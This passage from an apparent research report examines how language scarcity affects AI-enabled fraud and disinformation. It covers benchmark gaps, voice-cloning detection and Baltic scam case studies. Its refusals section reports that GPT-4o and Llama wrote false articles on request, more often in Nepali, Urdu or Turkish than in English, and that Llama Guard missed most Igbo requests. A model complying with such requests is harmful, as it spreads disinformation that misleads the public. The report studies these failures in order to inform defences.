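| Language | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.3% | 91.6% | 4.7 |
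| Hindi | 92.8% | 85.0% | 7.8 |
| Odia | 89.1% | 74.5% | 14.6 |
| Assamese | 90.0% | 73.2% | 16.8 |
| Sanskrit | 86.3% | 67.3% | 19.0 |

Open models also score lower than closed ones on other tests. On Irish grammar, *Irish-BLiMP* (2025) reports an average of 68.8% for closed models and 50.7% for open ones, where guessing would give about 50%. The gap can also appear in a dialect of a high-resource language. In *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025), closed models averaged 83% and 91% on two tests of Quebec French idioms, while open ones averaged 35% and 40%, even with the weakest excluded.

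Much of this gap may come from model size. The Quebec French tests didn't include open models as large as the closed ones because the researchers lacked the hardware to run them, and most of the open models in the Indian and African comparisons were also small. Even the best open-weight model in *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge, had only 31 billion parameters. It scored 91.0% in high-resource languages and 75.0% in low-resource ones. A misuser with money can rent computers that run much larger models.

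*Nsanku* (2026) is more informative here because it tested a large open-weight model, an earlier version of Kimi, on translation in Ghanaian languages. That model scored 20.87, compared with 26.88 for the best closed model. The gap is substantial, but *Nsanku* reports that it is narrowing.

None of these studies measures the delay in months, and a large gap in points may close quickly. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) had 53 models translate English passages into another language and back, then scored how much of the meaning survived, from 0 to 1. The average for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 for the earliest models, from May 2024, to 0.51 for the latest, from June 2026, while the average for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85.

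The open-weight delay is probably longer than four to eight months in most low-resource languages, but how much longer is unknown. A regional developer can shorten the delay, as the makers of Jais 2 did for Egyptian Arabic.

### Refusals by language

Closed models protect people only if they refuse harmful requests, and they may refuse less often in some languages than in others. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, collected claims that fact-checkers had debunked in eight parts of the world and turned them into 440 requests for articles presenting the claims as true. They translated every request into eight languages. Native speakers read the replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B and marked whether each model had written the article.

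Llama and GPT-4o both complied least often in English. For claims about Nigeria, Llama complied with 69% of requests for articles in English, 88% in Urdu and 100% in Nepali. For claims about Cameroon, GPT-4o complied with 77% in English, 93% in French and 100% in Urdu. Even the English rates are high, so the safeguards are weak in general and weaker in the other languages.

Igbo, a Nigerian language with the least data of the eight, was an exception because GPT-4o complied less often in it than in other languages. Khan and colleagues suggest that this model tends to refuse when its knowledge is poor, so the refusals may be due more to its limited Igbo than to good judgment.

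In a larger run, Khan and colleagues inserted names from 195 countries into the requests and collected 669,280 replies from Llama. They also used Llama to judge whether each reply complied. The table gives Llama's compliance rates for two kinds of request, and the share of all requests that a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, flagged as unsafe.

| Language | Complied, claims about a country | Complied, claims about a public figure | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 |
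|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 41% | 42.6% |
| French | 70% | 37% | 37.8% |
| Arabic | 80% | 69% | 46.7% |
| Farsi | 62% | 58% | 31.9% |
| Urdu | 74% | 68% | 50.3% |
| Turkish | 90% | 83% | 33.8% |
| Nepali | 81% | 76% | 42.2% |
| Igbo | 76% | 62% | 9.1% |

English no longer has the lowest rates. In English and French, Llama was far more cautious about named people than about countries, but in Farsi, Urdu, Turkish and Nepali it was only a little more cautious. Llama seems to have had training against defaming individuals that carried over poorly to those four languages. It would therefore be less cautious about writing a false story about a local politician in Turkish than in English.

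The two runs also gave different compliance rates. Human readers found that Llama almost always complied in Nepali, while Llama's own verdicts gave a lower rate. Its verdicts matched human ones about 90% of the time overall, but less often in Igbo. Across the eight languages, Khan and colleagues found no significant relationship between compliance and a language's share of a large web collection. A test with so few languages could easily have missed one, but the results don't support a simple rule that less data means fewer refusals. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

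### Why scarcity can weaken safety and output together

A model has to recognise what a harmful request is for in order to refuse it, and has to produce good text in the language in order to fulfil it. Both abilities depend on data, but models can usually read a small language before they can write it, so they might in principle recognise a harmful request before they could carry it out well. However, most safety research is in English, as Azime and colleagues point out, and a model may understand a request in Nepali without applying what it learned from English examples of refusal.

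This suggests that the most exposed languages are those that models write fluently but that safety training has largely missed. They fall between English, which models write well and in which they have had the most safety training, and languages with almost no data, where safeguards may fail but the output is also likely to be poor. A compliance rate alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, because Khan and colleagues' readers recorded whether a model wrote the article, not whether anyone would believe it.

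As models improve, more languages will move into that middle group unless developers extend safety work at the same time. Azime and colleagues rate how ready African languages are for inclusion in safety benchmarks. Their lowest group includes every language outside the FLORES-200 translation collection except Nigerian Pidgin. FLORES-200 covers 57 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. Moroccan Arabic (Darija) is better placed because it has more documents in FineWeb-2, a major web collection, than any other African language. That count relies on automatic language identification, which may mistake standard Arabic for Darija.

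### Detecting phishing and moderating posts

Safeguards can also filter a message after it is written and before anyone reads it. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the same emails in English and in translation, with 170 legitimate emails and 9 phishing emails per language. The table shows how many legitimate emails each model wrongly flagged.

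| Model | English | Bangla | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 12.9% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 30.6% | 17.1% | 24.7% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 44.1% | 44.7% | 41.2% |

Claude's false alarm rate rose from 2.4% in English to an average of 24.1% in the other languages, or from 4 emails to about 41. Users would soon ignore or switch off a filter that blocked a quarter of their ordinary mail. Each model still caught at least eight of the nine phishing emails in every language, but nine emails are too few to measure a detection rate precisely.

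Scarcity cannot explain all of this, because Chinese is a high-resource language and Grok-3 had its highest rate in Chinese. Translation may be part of the cause. A legitimate English email can sound stilted when translated into Bangla, and odd style is a common sign of phishing. A test with emails that Bangla speakers wrote themselves might produce fewer false alarms.

Social media platforms face a similar task when they moderate posts. Llama Guard 3 flagged a larger share of requests in Urdu than in English but very few in Igbo, which suggests that an automatic moderator can work in some smaller languages and fail in others. These figures cover only requests that it should have flagged, so the Urdu rate could reflect a tendency to flag too much.

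Dialects lack even tests of how well models handle them. Burkert and colleagues checked whether models could spot grammatical errors in 30 languages, but chose languages with settled spelling and an accepted standard. Their Arabic is Modern Standard Arabic, so the results don't cover Moroccan Arabic (Darija). Human moderators may not fill this gap, because many Arabs from further east struggle with Moroccan speech. If a platform sent all Arabic posts to the same reviewers, some Moroccan posts would go to people who could not judge them.

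Checking whether a post is true also requires sources. Khan and colleagues tested a system that searched the web to check whether claims were factual. It cut the generation of false articles by up to 53%, but it also blocked many true ones when it found no supporting reports. It usually did best on a region's claims when it searched in that region's language, but its accuracy in Igbo stayed low, probably because there was too little on the web. A better model would not solve that problem until someone publishes reliable local news.

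### Detecting synthetic speech

Software that detects synthetic speech depends less on vocabulary, because it can use traces that the generator leaves in the sound. In *ArFake*, Elsetohy, Ehab and colleagues (2025) used four speech generators to produce fakes in eight Arabic dialects, then trained a detector on these and real recordings. It scored 96% on fakes from generators included in its training and 97% on fakes from a generator left out of it, so several generators evidently leave some of the same traces.

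Detectors can also fail on unfamiliar dialects. One that wasn't trained on Sudanese Arabic may mistake the dialect's sounds for signs of a fake, or miss a fake that gets those sounds wrong. The 2026 ArA-DF contest had two tracks, one for detecting fakes across dialects and one for detecting them despite changes in sound quality, such as those from a different recording channel. *UZH-CL at ArA-DF 2026* (Farhadipour, Vukovic and Motlicek, 2026) describes one team's entries to both. The team adapted a large pretrained speech model by training less than 1% of its parameters, so defenders can draw on other languages much as Habibi's developers did. But different combinations of detectors worked best on the two tracks, and a real phone call can involve both problems at once.

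A detector's high accuracy score is also less useful than it sounds when fakes are rare. Suppose one call in a thousand is synthetic, and a detector correctly classifies 96% of real calls and 96% of synthetic ones. In a million calls, it would catch 960 of the 1,000 fakes and wrongly flag 39,960 real calls, which is more than 40 false alarms for each fake caught.

### Does scarcity hinder defenders longer than attackers?

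An attacker can discard bad output and needs only one model that works, while a defender has to judge every message and seldom be wrong. An attacker can adapt a general model with ordinary dialect text. The developer of a fraud filter would ideally have examples of fraud in the dialect, which are much harder to collect than ordinary text. Burkert and colleagues found that models can write fluently in a language and still miss errors in it. On a set with equal numbers of correct and faulty sentences, models flagged only 45% of the faulty ones.

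That last result is weaker evidence than it looks. Linguists had chosen those sentences because leading models got them wrong, and the same models did far better on ordinary errors. Grammar is also the wrong thing to check, since fluent AI text contains few mistakes. A filter needs to detect requests for urgent payment, which requires interpreting the message's meaning.

Defenders benefit if models learn to read Darija before they can write it convincingly. A phone company or a bank could then have a working text filter before an outsider could generate a convincing message. The phishing test is consistent with this, because the models still caught nearly all the translated phishing messages. Their false alarms are a serious problem, but developers can reduce them with ordinary, legitimate messages in the language, which are easier to obtain than examples of fraud.

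The evidence therefore does not establish that scarce language data itself holds defenders back for longer than attackers. A more likely reason for defenders' delay is that nobody has paid for the work. A fraudster can use a free model on the day of its release, whereas bank staff have to choose a filter, test it in Darija and persuade managers that Moroccan customers need it. Live voice calls are harder to defend, because a filter cannot correctly assess Darija that its speech recogniser has transcribed wrongly.

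### Defences that do not depend on language

Many defences against fraud don't require anyone to analyse the words of a call or message. A bank can hold a large first payment to a new recipient for a day, whatever language the caller spoke. An email provider can check whether a message really came from a bank's domain, using records that the bank publishes. A person who gets an alarming call from someone claiming to be a relative can hang up and ring the relative on a number they already have.

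Such a call might have ended the California kidnapping fraud, and it would work equally well in Casablanca. Its advantage over public notices about AI voices, which did not make listeners better at spotting fakes, is that the mother would not have to notice anything wrong with the voice.

These measures have gaps. Checking the sender's domain does not help with a message from an unknown phone number, and a victim of a romance scam may still confirm a transfer after a payment delay. Frightened people may not hang up and call back, especially if the caller orders them to stay on the line. Banks and phone companies also have to adopt the measures, and customers have to know about them. For Moroccans who cannot read, the advice to call back has to be in spoken Darija or Amazigh.

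These defences do little against political audio, because there is no payment to delay and the listener usually can't ring the politician. Exposing a fake recording in Darija still depends on the politician's denial, or on journalists who know the dialect and can trace where the recording came from.

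## Cases in which a language barrier is said to have fallen

Police, bankers and security companies say AI has ended the protection that Icelandic, Japanese and Estonian gave their speakers. Fluent scam calls in Latvia and a faked voice in Sudan raised the same suspicion. These cases matter because they involve actual misuse, while a benchmark can show only that a model was capable of it. But fraud can also increase because criminals hire native speakers, or because sending money abroad becomes easier.

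### Iceland, 2018–2019

Google Translate added Icelandic in 2009, but experts cited in Insurance Journal thought that translation apps only became good enough to help an outsider pass as an Icelander around 2018. Earlier versions had translated the Icelandic word for "youth" as "Youtube".

In 2019, criminals posing as directors or chairmen emailed Icelandic companies, sports clubs and residents' associations to ask for a quick payment. Landsbankinn, a large bank, saw about six times as many cases of online fraud as the year before. The police estimated that foreign scammers had taken $13 million in twelve months.

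Police detective Dadi Gunnarsson found direct evidence that a machine wrote some of these emails. He recognised the awkward syntax and capital letters that Google Translate tends to produce, although he thought the text read remarkably well.

The main rival explanation is that the government lifted limits on transfers abroad, in place since the financial crisis, only months before the apps became good enough. The published figures don't separate the two effects. A count of cases by language might, because better translation helps only with messages in Icelandic, while unrestricted transfers make fraud more profitable in any language. At least one victim, the fishing entrepreneur Kristjan Asgeirsson, probably fell for a message in English, since he lost $68,000 to someone posing as an American business associate. Icelanders also had little experience of online fraud, so the first victims may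 have been unusually easy to deceive.

The two changes probably worked together. Most Icelanders read English well, so criminals could have exploited free transfers with emails in English, but an English email from the manager of an Icelandic football club would look strange. Translation let criminals impersonate such a manager, and free transfers made doing so profitable. The case also suggests that a short email can be very poorly written and still deceive people, since these worked despite visible mistakes, years before language models could write fluent Icelandic.

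### Japan, 2025

The security company Proofpoint counted a record 770 million scam emails worldwide in May 2025. It analysed the 240 million that contained data about the sender and found that 81.4% of them targeted Japanese speakers, according to The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May* (2025). That is about 195 million emails, or a quarter of the total, so the data don't support the headline's claim about all scam emails.

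Two Proofpoint executives said that generative AI had removed the language barrier that once hindered phishing in Japan. Yukimi Sota told reporters that unnatural wording used to give fraudulent emails away. Ryan Kalember, quoted in The Record's *Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten*, said that phishing in Japanese had been rare for years because hackers could not write the language or match its etiquette.

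But *CoGUI Phish Kit Targets Japan with Millions of Messages*, a technical report by their own company, Proofpoint, states that high-volume phishing in Japan "is not new" and refers to a report Proofpoint published on the subject in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. It traces much of the recent volume to CoGUI, a ready-made package for running fake websites. Several Chinese-speaking groups probably use CoGUI, and criminals sent 172 million messages with it in January 2025 alone. Sota, too, said that most scam emails to Japan came from one Chinese-language program, and that their number fell sharply over the Lunar New Year.

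The timing fits the kit better than AI. Scammers sent between 100 and 200 million emails a month worldwide before 2025, and then more than 500 million. Language models had been writing good Japanese for about two years by then, whereas Proofpoint first saw CoGUI in October 2024.

Bulk phishing also requires very little writing. One CoGUI campaign told people to update their Amazon accounts to protect them. A single competent translator could supply that sentence for millions of emails, or the criminals could copy a genuine notice. Kalember's own example was a supplier asking a school district to change its payment details. A language model would help much more with that kind of email, but such emails are rare, and an increase would hardly show in a total of hundreds of millions.

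Proofpoint sells protection against scam emails, so it gains from alarm about them. Even if its executives are right, Japanese is a high-resource language, so the case is a poor guide to languages with little data. It is better evidence that once good text is available, the number of attacks depends on who builds the tools to send it.

### Estonia, 2025

For years, many Estonians could recognise a scam because the caller spoke Russian or the message contained bad Estonian. This did not help Estonia's large Russian-speaking minority, who were the scam call centres' main targets in 2022. National losses were between 5 and 10 million euros a year, according to BB.LV's *Consciously deceiving their own*, a report on Estonian journalists' investigation of the scams.

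Estonians lost 29 million euros to scams in 2025, three times as much as the year before. *A surge in scams costs Estonian people 29 million euros*, from the state's Information System Authority (RIA), attributes this to the collapse of the language barrier. Some accounts say AI caused the collapse. Digital Watch's *AI fuels rise in cyber scams*, for example, links the losses to criminals who use AI to generate fluent messages in Estonian.

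RIA's own explanation focuses mostly on human callers. Its yearbook article, *Cyberspace in 2025*, says that foreign call centres have recruited Estonian speakers, and that a single scam often involves two or three of them in different roles. "So far, phone scams have been carried out by real people," it says. RIA expects calls from machines in the coming years but thinks they will be less persuasive at first. It does attribute phishing emails, messages and websites to AI, and it found more scam websites in 2025 than ever before.

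Other Estonian officials have said AI plays a larger role. ERR News' *Phone scammers using Estonian numbers, building trust to target victims* reports a police warning that scammers were using AI to make calls in Estonian and imitate people the victims knew. But the police official quoted, Urmet Tambre, talks about local phone numbers, automated dialling and new cover stories, and gives no example of an artificial voice. In ERR News' *Bank fraud on the rise in Estonia with €6.1 million stolen* (2025), a manager at Citadele Bank mentions Estonian speech and AI together without saying what part AI played. Baltic News' *People have lost nearly EUR 5 mln to scams this year* reports that the Estonian Banking Association had already announced in an earlier year that AI had overcome the language barrier. Losses for the first nine months of that year were still below 5 million euros, so if the association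 was right, the barrier fell well before losses surged.

The loss figures are less helpful than they look, because different bodies count different things:

| Source of the figure | What it is said to cover | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIA | All fraud | About €10 million | €29 million |
| Banking Association | All fraud | – | Nearly €31 million |
| Head of the police fraud centre | Ukrainian call centres | €15 million | €34 million |
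| Police (2024), Banking Association (2025) | Scam calls | Over €7 million | Nearly €11.5 million |

RIA's 2024 figure follows from its statement that losses tripled. The call-centre figures come from Lenta.ru's *Украинские мошеннические кол-центры возобновили работу* (2026), a Russian report on a Ukrainian newspaper's interview with Jaagup Toompuu, the head of the police fraud centre. Ukrainian call centres cannot have taken more than all fraudsters together, so the call-centre row probably covers more than its label suggests.

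The last row is evidence that hired callers did not cause the whole surge. The Estonian Banking Association's *Prevention of fraud* attributes little more than a third of 2025 losses to scam calls. If its figure is comparable with the police figure for 2024, losses from calls grew by about 60%, while losses from all other fraud grew roughly sixfold. AI could have contributed to those other frauds, which include fake investment platforms. RIA describes a deepfake video in which President Alar Karis seemed to promote one such platform. However, investment fraud often involves a supposed adviser on the phone, so the banking association and the police may have classified the cases differently.

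### Latvia, from 2021

Latvian speakers could once test a suspicious caller by answering in Latvian. The Latvian State Police recommended this because most of the fraudsters spoke Russian. Many Swedbank customers avoided being defrauded because the callers could not answer questions in Latvian.

In July 2021, Swedbank reported automated scam calls in Latvian, and one of its managers attributed them to advancing technology, according to The Baltic Times' *Telephone scammers have started using robocalls also in Latvian* (2021). A robocall plays a prepared message and cannot hold a conversation. The message could have been generated with a synthetic voice or recorded by a paid Latvian speaker.

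Live scam calls in perfectly fluent Latvian began in late 2022, according to a fraud specialist at the bank SEB interviewed in ERR News' *SEB: Telephone scammers try to psychologically paralyze their victims*. That date almost rules out AI, because no system available then could hold a fluent phone conversation in Latvian. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and it could neither speak nor listen.

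In December 2025, police raided call centres in three Ukrainian cities and arrested 12 Latvian citizens, who had telephoned people in Latvia in their own language. BB.LV's *Consciously went to Ukraine to deceive residents of Latvia* (2025) puts the Latvian victims' losses at over 2 million euros. Another BB.LV article, *How fraudsters deceive Latvian seniors* (2026), says that hearing Latvian often convinced victims.

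The change is hard to see in national loss figures. FIU Latvia (2022), the country's financial intelligence unit, reported that customers of the four largest banks lost 9.5 million euros in the first ten months of 2022 and that losses to phone fraud were already rising dramatically, so the rise began before fluent callers became common. *Scammers exploit holiday rush as losses top €18 million* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that people in Latvia lost more than 18 million euros in the first ten months of 2026. This later figure covers the whole country, not just customers of the four largest banks, so losses may have grown by less than the comparison suggests.

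Latvia is also a useful check on the Estonian case. The two languages are unrelated, but both are small, and AI models did not become good at Latvian years before Estonian. If the language barrier depended on AI, it should have fallen in both countries at about the same time. But fluent calls seem to have spread in Latvia more than two years earlier, which could easily happen if criminals recruited there first.

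### The market for native speakers

Recruitment of this kind is common. Eurojust's *Fraudulent call centres in Ukraine rolled up* (2025) reports that the network with the Latvian callers employed about 100 people from various European countries and paid them up to 7% of the money they took. In Albania, police closed call centres whose operators worked in groups of six to eight, with separate groups for languages such as German, Greek and Spanish. The operators earned about 800 euros a month plus commission, according to Eurojust (2026).

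Speakers of smaller languages seem to cost criminals more. When journalists from Estonia's public broadcaster and the newspaper *Äripäev* answered an advertisement for Estonian or Lithuanian speakers to work in Uzhhorod, in western Ukraine, it promised free flights and up to 5,000 euros a week. The terms they later heard were much less generous, with a salary of $1,600 and 10% of the takings. Criminals' job advertisements are unreliable, and Eurojust notes that the network in Ukraine never paid the bonuses it promised. Even so, recruiters would have little reason to offer such terms if software could already make the calls as well as people can. This is better evidence of AI's limits in live Estonian calls than any official's opinion, although it may already be out of date.

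Criminals need only a few such recruits to target speakers of a small language. The recruiter claimed to have at least seven Estonian speakers in Uzhhorod. In another Estonian case, criminals took about 600,000 euros from 59 people in six months.

To work in a new language, a scam call centre needs either speakers who are willing to commit fraud or a model with enough data in that language. The order in which languages become usable can therefore differ between hired callers and AI. Moroccan Arabic has many speakers but little data, so a call centre would probably find Moroccan callers long before it found software that could replace them.

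### When the call centres went quiet

In August 2026, Ukraine announced that it had closed 94 fraudulent call centres. SC Media's *Ukraine shuts down 94 fraudulent call centers in nationwide crackdown* (2026) reports 411 searches and the seizure of 1,794 workstations. Lenta.ru's *В Эстонии заметили одну деталь после закрытия кол-центров на Украине* (2026) reports that Toompuu told the newspaper Postimees that Estonia had registered no phone fraud committed that month. Calls in Estonian returned on 15 and 16 September, and he thought the same centres were very likely behind them. Lithuanian losses to phone fraud also halved in three months, and a banker there saw a connection with Ukraine, according to Diena.lt's *Sukčiavimo aukų statistikoje* (2026).

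Lenta.ru is a Russian outlet with an obvious interest in publicising Ukrainian crime, but Toompuu made these statements to Estonian and Ukrainian journalists. They are strong evidence that a few call centres in one country made most of the calls to Estonia. They are weaker evidence that the callers were people, since calls from a centre that used AI would also stop when the police took its computers. But the owners of such a centre could probably restart the software elsewhere within days, while a centre that relies on Estonian speakers has to find new premises for them or hire replacements. The calls stopped for about six weeks, which fits human callers better.

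The growth of this industry is one explanation for the Baltic surge. Sukhov (2026), in *The rise and fall of Ukraine's scam call center industry*, cites a United Nations estimate of 1,500 such centres in Ukraine in 2023. He describes how the war distracted the police, corrupt officials sold protection, and centres that had targeted Russians on an unprecedented scale turned increasingly to Europe. Ukrainian callers never faced a language barrier with Russians, so fraud can grow quickly without such a barrier falling. *Scammers paradise* (2026), by the organised crime research group GI-TOC, likewise found a steep increase in most of the Eurasian countries it studied.

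Phone technology contributed too. Fraudsters learned to make foreign calls appear to come from Estonian numbers, and Tambre thought this had restored people's trust in calls. Telephone companies have since made numbers harder to fake.

Losses in Estonia stopped growing in 2026, even before the raids. Tähismaa (2026), in *Kelmid petsid Eesti elanikelt poole aastaga välja 13,2 miljonit eurot*, reports losses of 13.2 million euros for the first half of the year, slightly less than half of RIA's total for 2025. If AI were the main cause of the surge, one would expect losses to have kept growing, because language models continued to improve over that period. Better call blocking and public warnings could have hidden some of AI's effect.

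Estonian speakers lost much of their language's protection in 2025, and call centres that had once concentrated on Russian speakers targeted everyone. The evidence suggests that the call centres hired Estonians to make the calls. AI probably helped with messages and websites, but nobody has measured how much.

### Sudan, 2023

In Sudan, the barrier was the difficulty of imitating a particular person's voice, since millions of people could already speak the dialect. From late August 2023, a few months into the country's civil war, an anonymous TikTok channel posted "leaked recordings" of Omar al-Bashir, the president whom the army overthrew in 2019. The clips got hundreds of thousands of views.

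The BBC investigated the clips in *AI: Voice cloning tech emerges in Sudan civil war* (2023). A Sudan specialist at its monitoring service thought the voice sounded like Bashir but doubted that a man so ill could speak so clearly. A user of X provided the decisive clue, noticing that the words in the first clip matched a live broadcast from two days earlier by a Sudanese commentator known as Al Insirafi. The two recordings ran in perfect sync when played together. Hany Farid, a forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, found similar patterns of speech and silence in both. The BBC traced at least four more clips to Al Insirafi's broadcasts and found no evidence that he was involved.

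Somebody had evidently used voice conversion to make Al Insirafi's speech sound like Bashir's. A real Sudanese speaker therefore supplied the dialect, the arguments and the timing, so the shortage of Sudanese recordings for training was no obstacle. The case provides no evidence that a model could produce spoken Sudanese Arabic without a human speaker in 2023.

The main alternative explanation is that the voice was an impressionist's, but a human mimic could not easily match another man's pauses so exactly. The effect on listeners is much less certain. People may have viewed the clip without believing it, and the poor sound, which imitated a bad phone line, may have hidden faults but also made some people suspicious. TikTok removed the account only after the BBC contacted the company.

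African Arguments' *The Deepfake is a powerful weapon in the war in Sudan* describes a March 2024 recording in which the head of the army seemed to order the killing of civilians.

### Comparing the evidence

| Case | What protected speakers | What changed | Reported scale | Main rival to AI | Evidence that AI was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland, 2018–2019 | Poor translation software | Translation became usable | About six times as many cases at one bank | Free transfers abroad | Strong for some emails, which had typical machine errors |
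| Japan, 2025 | Difficult language and etiquette | Mass emails in natural Japanese | 81.4% of 240 million analysed emails | A Chinese-language phishing kit | Weak, mainly the opinions of a security company |
| Estonia, 2025 | Callers spoke Russian, messages had errors | Fluent callers and messages | €29 million, three times the year before | Hired Estonian speakers | Weak for calls, better for messages and websites |
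| Latvia, from 2021 | Callers could not answer in Latvian | Recorded calls, then fluent callers | Over €2 million taken by one network | Hired Latvian speakers | Almost none for live calls |
| Sudan, 2023 | Few people could imitate Bashir | Voice conversion | Hundreds of thousands of views | An impressionist | Strong, since the clips matched another man's broadcasts |

In the two cases with strong evidence, AI had an easier task than in the other three. Icelandic victims accepted short emails that contained mistakes, and in Sudan the software only had to change a voice. None of the five cases shows a model holding a convincing conversation in a low-resource language.

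Investigators also needed some luck in both cases. They could identify the Icelandic emails because Google Translate made recognisable mistakes, and the Sudanese clips because the forger took the speech from a public broadcast. If he had recorded a friend instead, nobody could have found a match. An email written by a current model in fluent Icelandic would look much like one from an Icelander. Proof of AI's involvement is therefore likely to become rarer as AI improves, unless police seize the criminals' computers or a company finds the activity in its own records.

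Good writing doesn't prove that AI was used, either. In September 2026, fraudsters in Latvia copied a government website for cancer screening and used the copy to get into people's bank accounts. They didn't need a model or a Latvian speaker to write the text, because the health authorities had already written it.

### Why an absence of reports proves little

A lack of reported cases in a language does not show that the barrier still holds there. A case becomes public only if the victim notices the fraud and reports it, the police or a journalist works out how it happened, and somebody publishes the result. Daily Baltic's *AI helps cybercriminals target victims more precisely* (2026) cites a European study in which only 39% of crime victims had gone to the police. If an awareness campaign raised that share to 50%, reports would increase by 28% even if the number of crimes stayed the same.

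The rest of the chain is often weaker outside Europe. The BBC could consult Sudan specialists, but its investigation still depended on a stranger who recognised a broadcast. The case's entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harm from AI, dates from May 2025, about 21 months after the first clips (*Incident 1087*, 2025). A similar fake in a smaller language, circulating only in private messages, might never be recorded in such a database. Only the Sudan case, of the five, involves an Arabic dialect, and none involves an Indian regional language or a language of sub-Saharan Africa such as Igbo. That gap is not evidence that speakers of these languages are safe, because the shortage of specialists and published text that hinders AI also hinders the people who would expose its misuse.

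Scams in a language may also be rare because criminals have not bothered to use it. Estonians were fairly safe from scam callers fluent in Estonian in 2023, although criminals were already using Latvian speakers by then and could presumably have recruited Estonians in the same way. GI-TOC found less scam activity in Armenia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan than in Ukraine, Russia and Georgia. Many people in the first three countries understand Russian, so their own languages cannot fully explain the difference.

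Fraudsters may be least likely to target varieties, like Frisian, whose speakers also use a larger language. Speakers of Võro, a small language of south-eastern Estonia, know Estonian and would expect a bank to use it. If fraudsters never use Võro, that will show that they have little to gain from it, but it will not show how well a model can speak it.

Failed attempts are much better evidence that a barrier holds. Before 2021, fraudsters phoned Latvian speakers, in whom they were clearly interested as victims, but failed to defraud some of them because they could not answer in Latvian. Such failures seldom appear in crime statistics because nobody loses money.

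Surveys could record such cases. In the European study, three-quarters of the 22,200 people questioned had encountered fraud in the previous year. Researchers could ask such people which language the fraudster used and what made them suspicious. ERR News' *Scammers stay one step ahead of state and businesses* reports that Telia, one of Estonia's largest telephone companies, already uses a robot that answers scam calls to waste the callers' time. If such robots also logged the language of each call, telephone companies could learn which languages fraudsters were attempting, including those in which nobody had yet been deceived.

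## Estimating the arrival date for a given variety

Crime reports are too late and too rare to show when AI-generated text or speech became good enough for misuse in a given language or dialect. A forecast has to be based instead on what the tools can do, who can get them, and what someone would gain by using them to deceive people. The model below is original to this report, and nobody has tested it on past cases. Its main use is to show which facts a forecast depends on.

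### Three routes and three conditions

AI offers three routes past a language barrier: generated text, text-to-speech (TTS) and voice conversion. A route opens for a given misuse once the output is good enough, the tools are accessible and using them pays. The misuse arrives when any one route opens:

Opening of a route = latest of (quality date, access date, payoff date)

Arrival date = earliest opening among the routes

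With invented dates, the calculation looks like this:

| Route | Quality | Access | Payoff | Opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | 2029 | 2030 | 2026 | 2030 |
| TTS | 2031 | 2031 | 2027 | 2031 |
| Voice conversion | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 | 2028 |

The misuse arrives in 2028, through voice conversion. Even if better safeguards delayed text-to-speech until 2040, speakers would still lose their protection in 2028. That protection lasts only until the easiest method works, so a forecaster who studies only the most impressive technology can be wrong about the date by years.

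Each misuse needs its own estimated date, based only on the routes that suit it. For example, voice conversion requires a person to speak every message, so it cannot bring forward the date for a million automated calls. The earliest of these dates is the arrival date for the variety as a whole, though other misuses may become possible only later.

Uncertainty affects the two steps in opposite ways. If three independent routes each have a 30% chance of opening by the end of 2028, the chance that at least one opens by then is 66% (1 − 0.7³). But if a route needs three independent conditions, each with a 70% chance of being in place by then, the chance of all three is only 34% (0.7³). In practice the dates are linked, since a single free release can supply both quality and access, so the first figure would be lower and the second higher. Still, a forecaster who combines only the most likely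 dates will miss both effects.

### Measuring the lag behind English

The transfer lag is the time between a capability's appearance in English and in another variety. Voice cloning is a good capability to measure because its main advances have known dates. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presented Microsoft's VALL-E in January 2023. The model was trained on 60,000 hours of English speech, while earlier systems had used at most 600, and it needed only three seconds of a stranger's voice. On one of two English test sets, listeners found its speech as natural as real recordings. *VALL-E 2* (2024) reported human parity on both sets in June 2024. F5-TTS, the free model on which Habibi builds, appeared in October 2024, and Habibi appeared in January 2026.

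Habibi may not be the right end point, because Doan and colleagues had already reported convincing speech in Arabic dialects in August 2024. The table gives the lag in months for each combination.

| Starting point in English | To Doan and colleagues, August 2024 | To Habibi, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VALL-E, January 2023 | 19 | 36 |
| VALL-E 2, June 2024 | 2 | 19 |
| F5-TTS, October 2024 | −2 | 15 |

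The negative figure arises because Doan and colleagues adapted an older model and finished before F5-TTS came out.

The 36 months from VALL-E to Habibi include two delays. Microsoft did not release VALL-E, and F5-TTS appeared 21 months after it. Adapting F5-TTS to Arabic dialects took another 15 months. If only a company's laboratory has shown a new capability, a forecaster should expect both delays after the demonstration. If a free English model already exists, only the time for adaptation remains. For a capability that appears in English in January 2027, a 15-month lag means arrival in Moroccan Arabic in April 2028, and a 36-month lag means January 2030.

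People willing to pay had a shorter wait. ElevenLabs already had a Moroccan voice in its library when Chen and colleagues compared its system with Habibi. The sample they used is a sales pitch in Darija to people who need a voice for their advertisements.

Computing accounts for little of the 15 months. Chen and colleagues trained each Habibi model in about two days on eight processors, or 384 processor-hours. Zhu and colleagues trained OmniVoice, which covers 646 languages, in under ten days on eight similar processors, or about 1,850 processor-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 per processor-hour, a Habibi model would cost roughly $1,150 to train and OmniVoice $5,600. Chen and colleagues spent about another 8,000 processor-hours on experiments, but later developers can read the results for free. Most of the delay probably came from collecting recordings and waiting for somebody to take an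 interest. Both should take less time now that the recordings, methods and tests are public, so past lags may overestimate future ones.

### Counting the varieties that are still waiting

An average of past lags can also be too short, because it leaves out every variety that the technology has not yet reached. The table below follows ten varieties from the appearance of VALL-E. The event is the first known test, in that variety, of TTS that can clone a voice from a short sample. For OmniVoice, the last column gives the share of letters that a speech recogniser got wrong, with the figure for real speakers in brackets.

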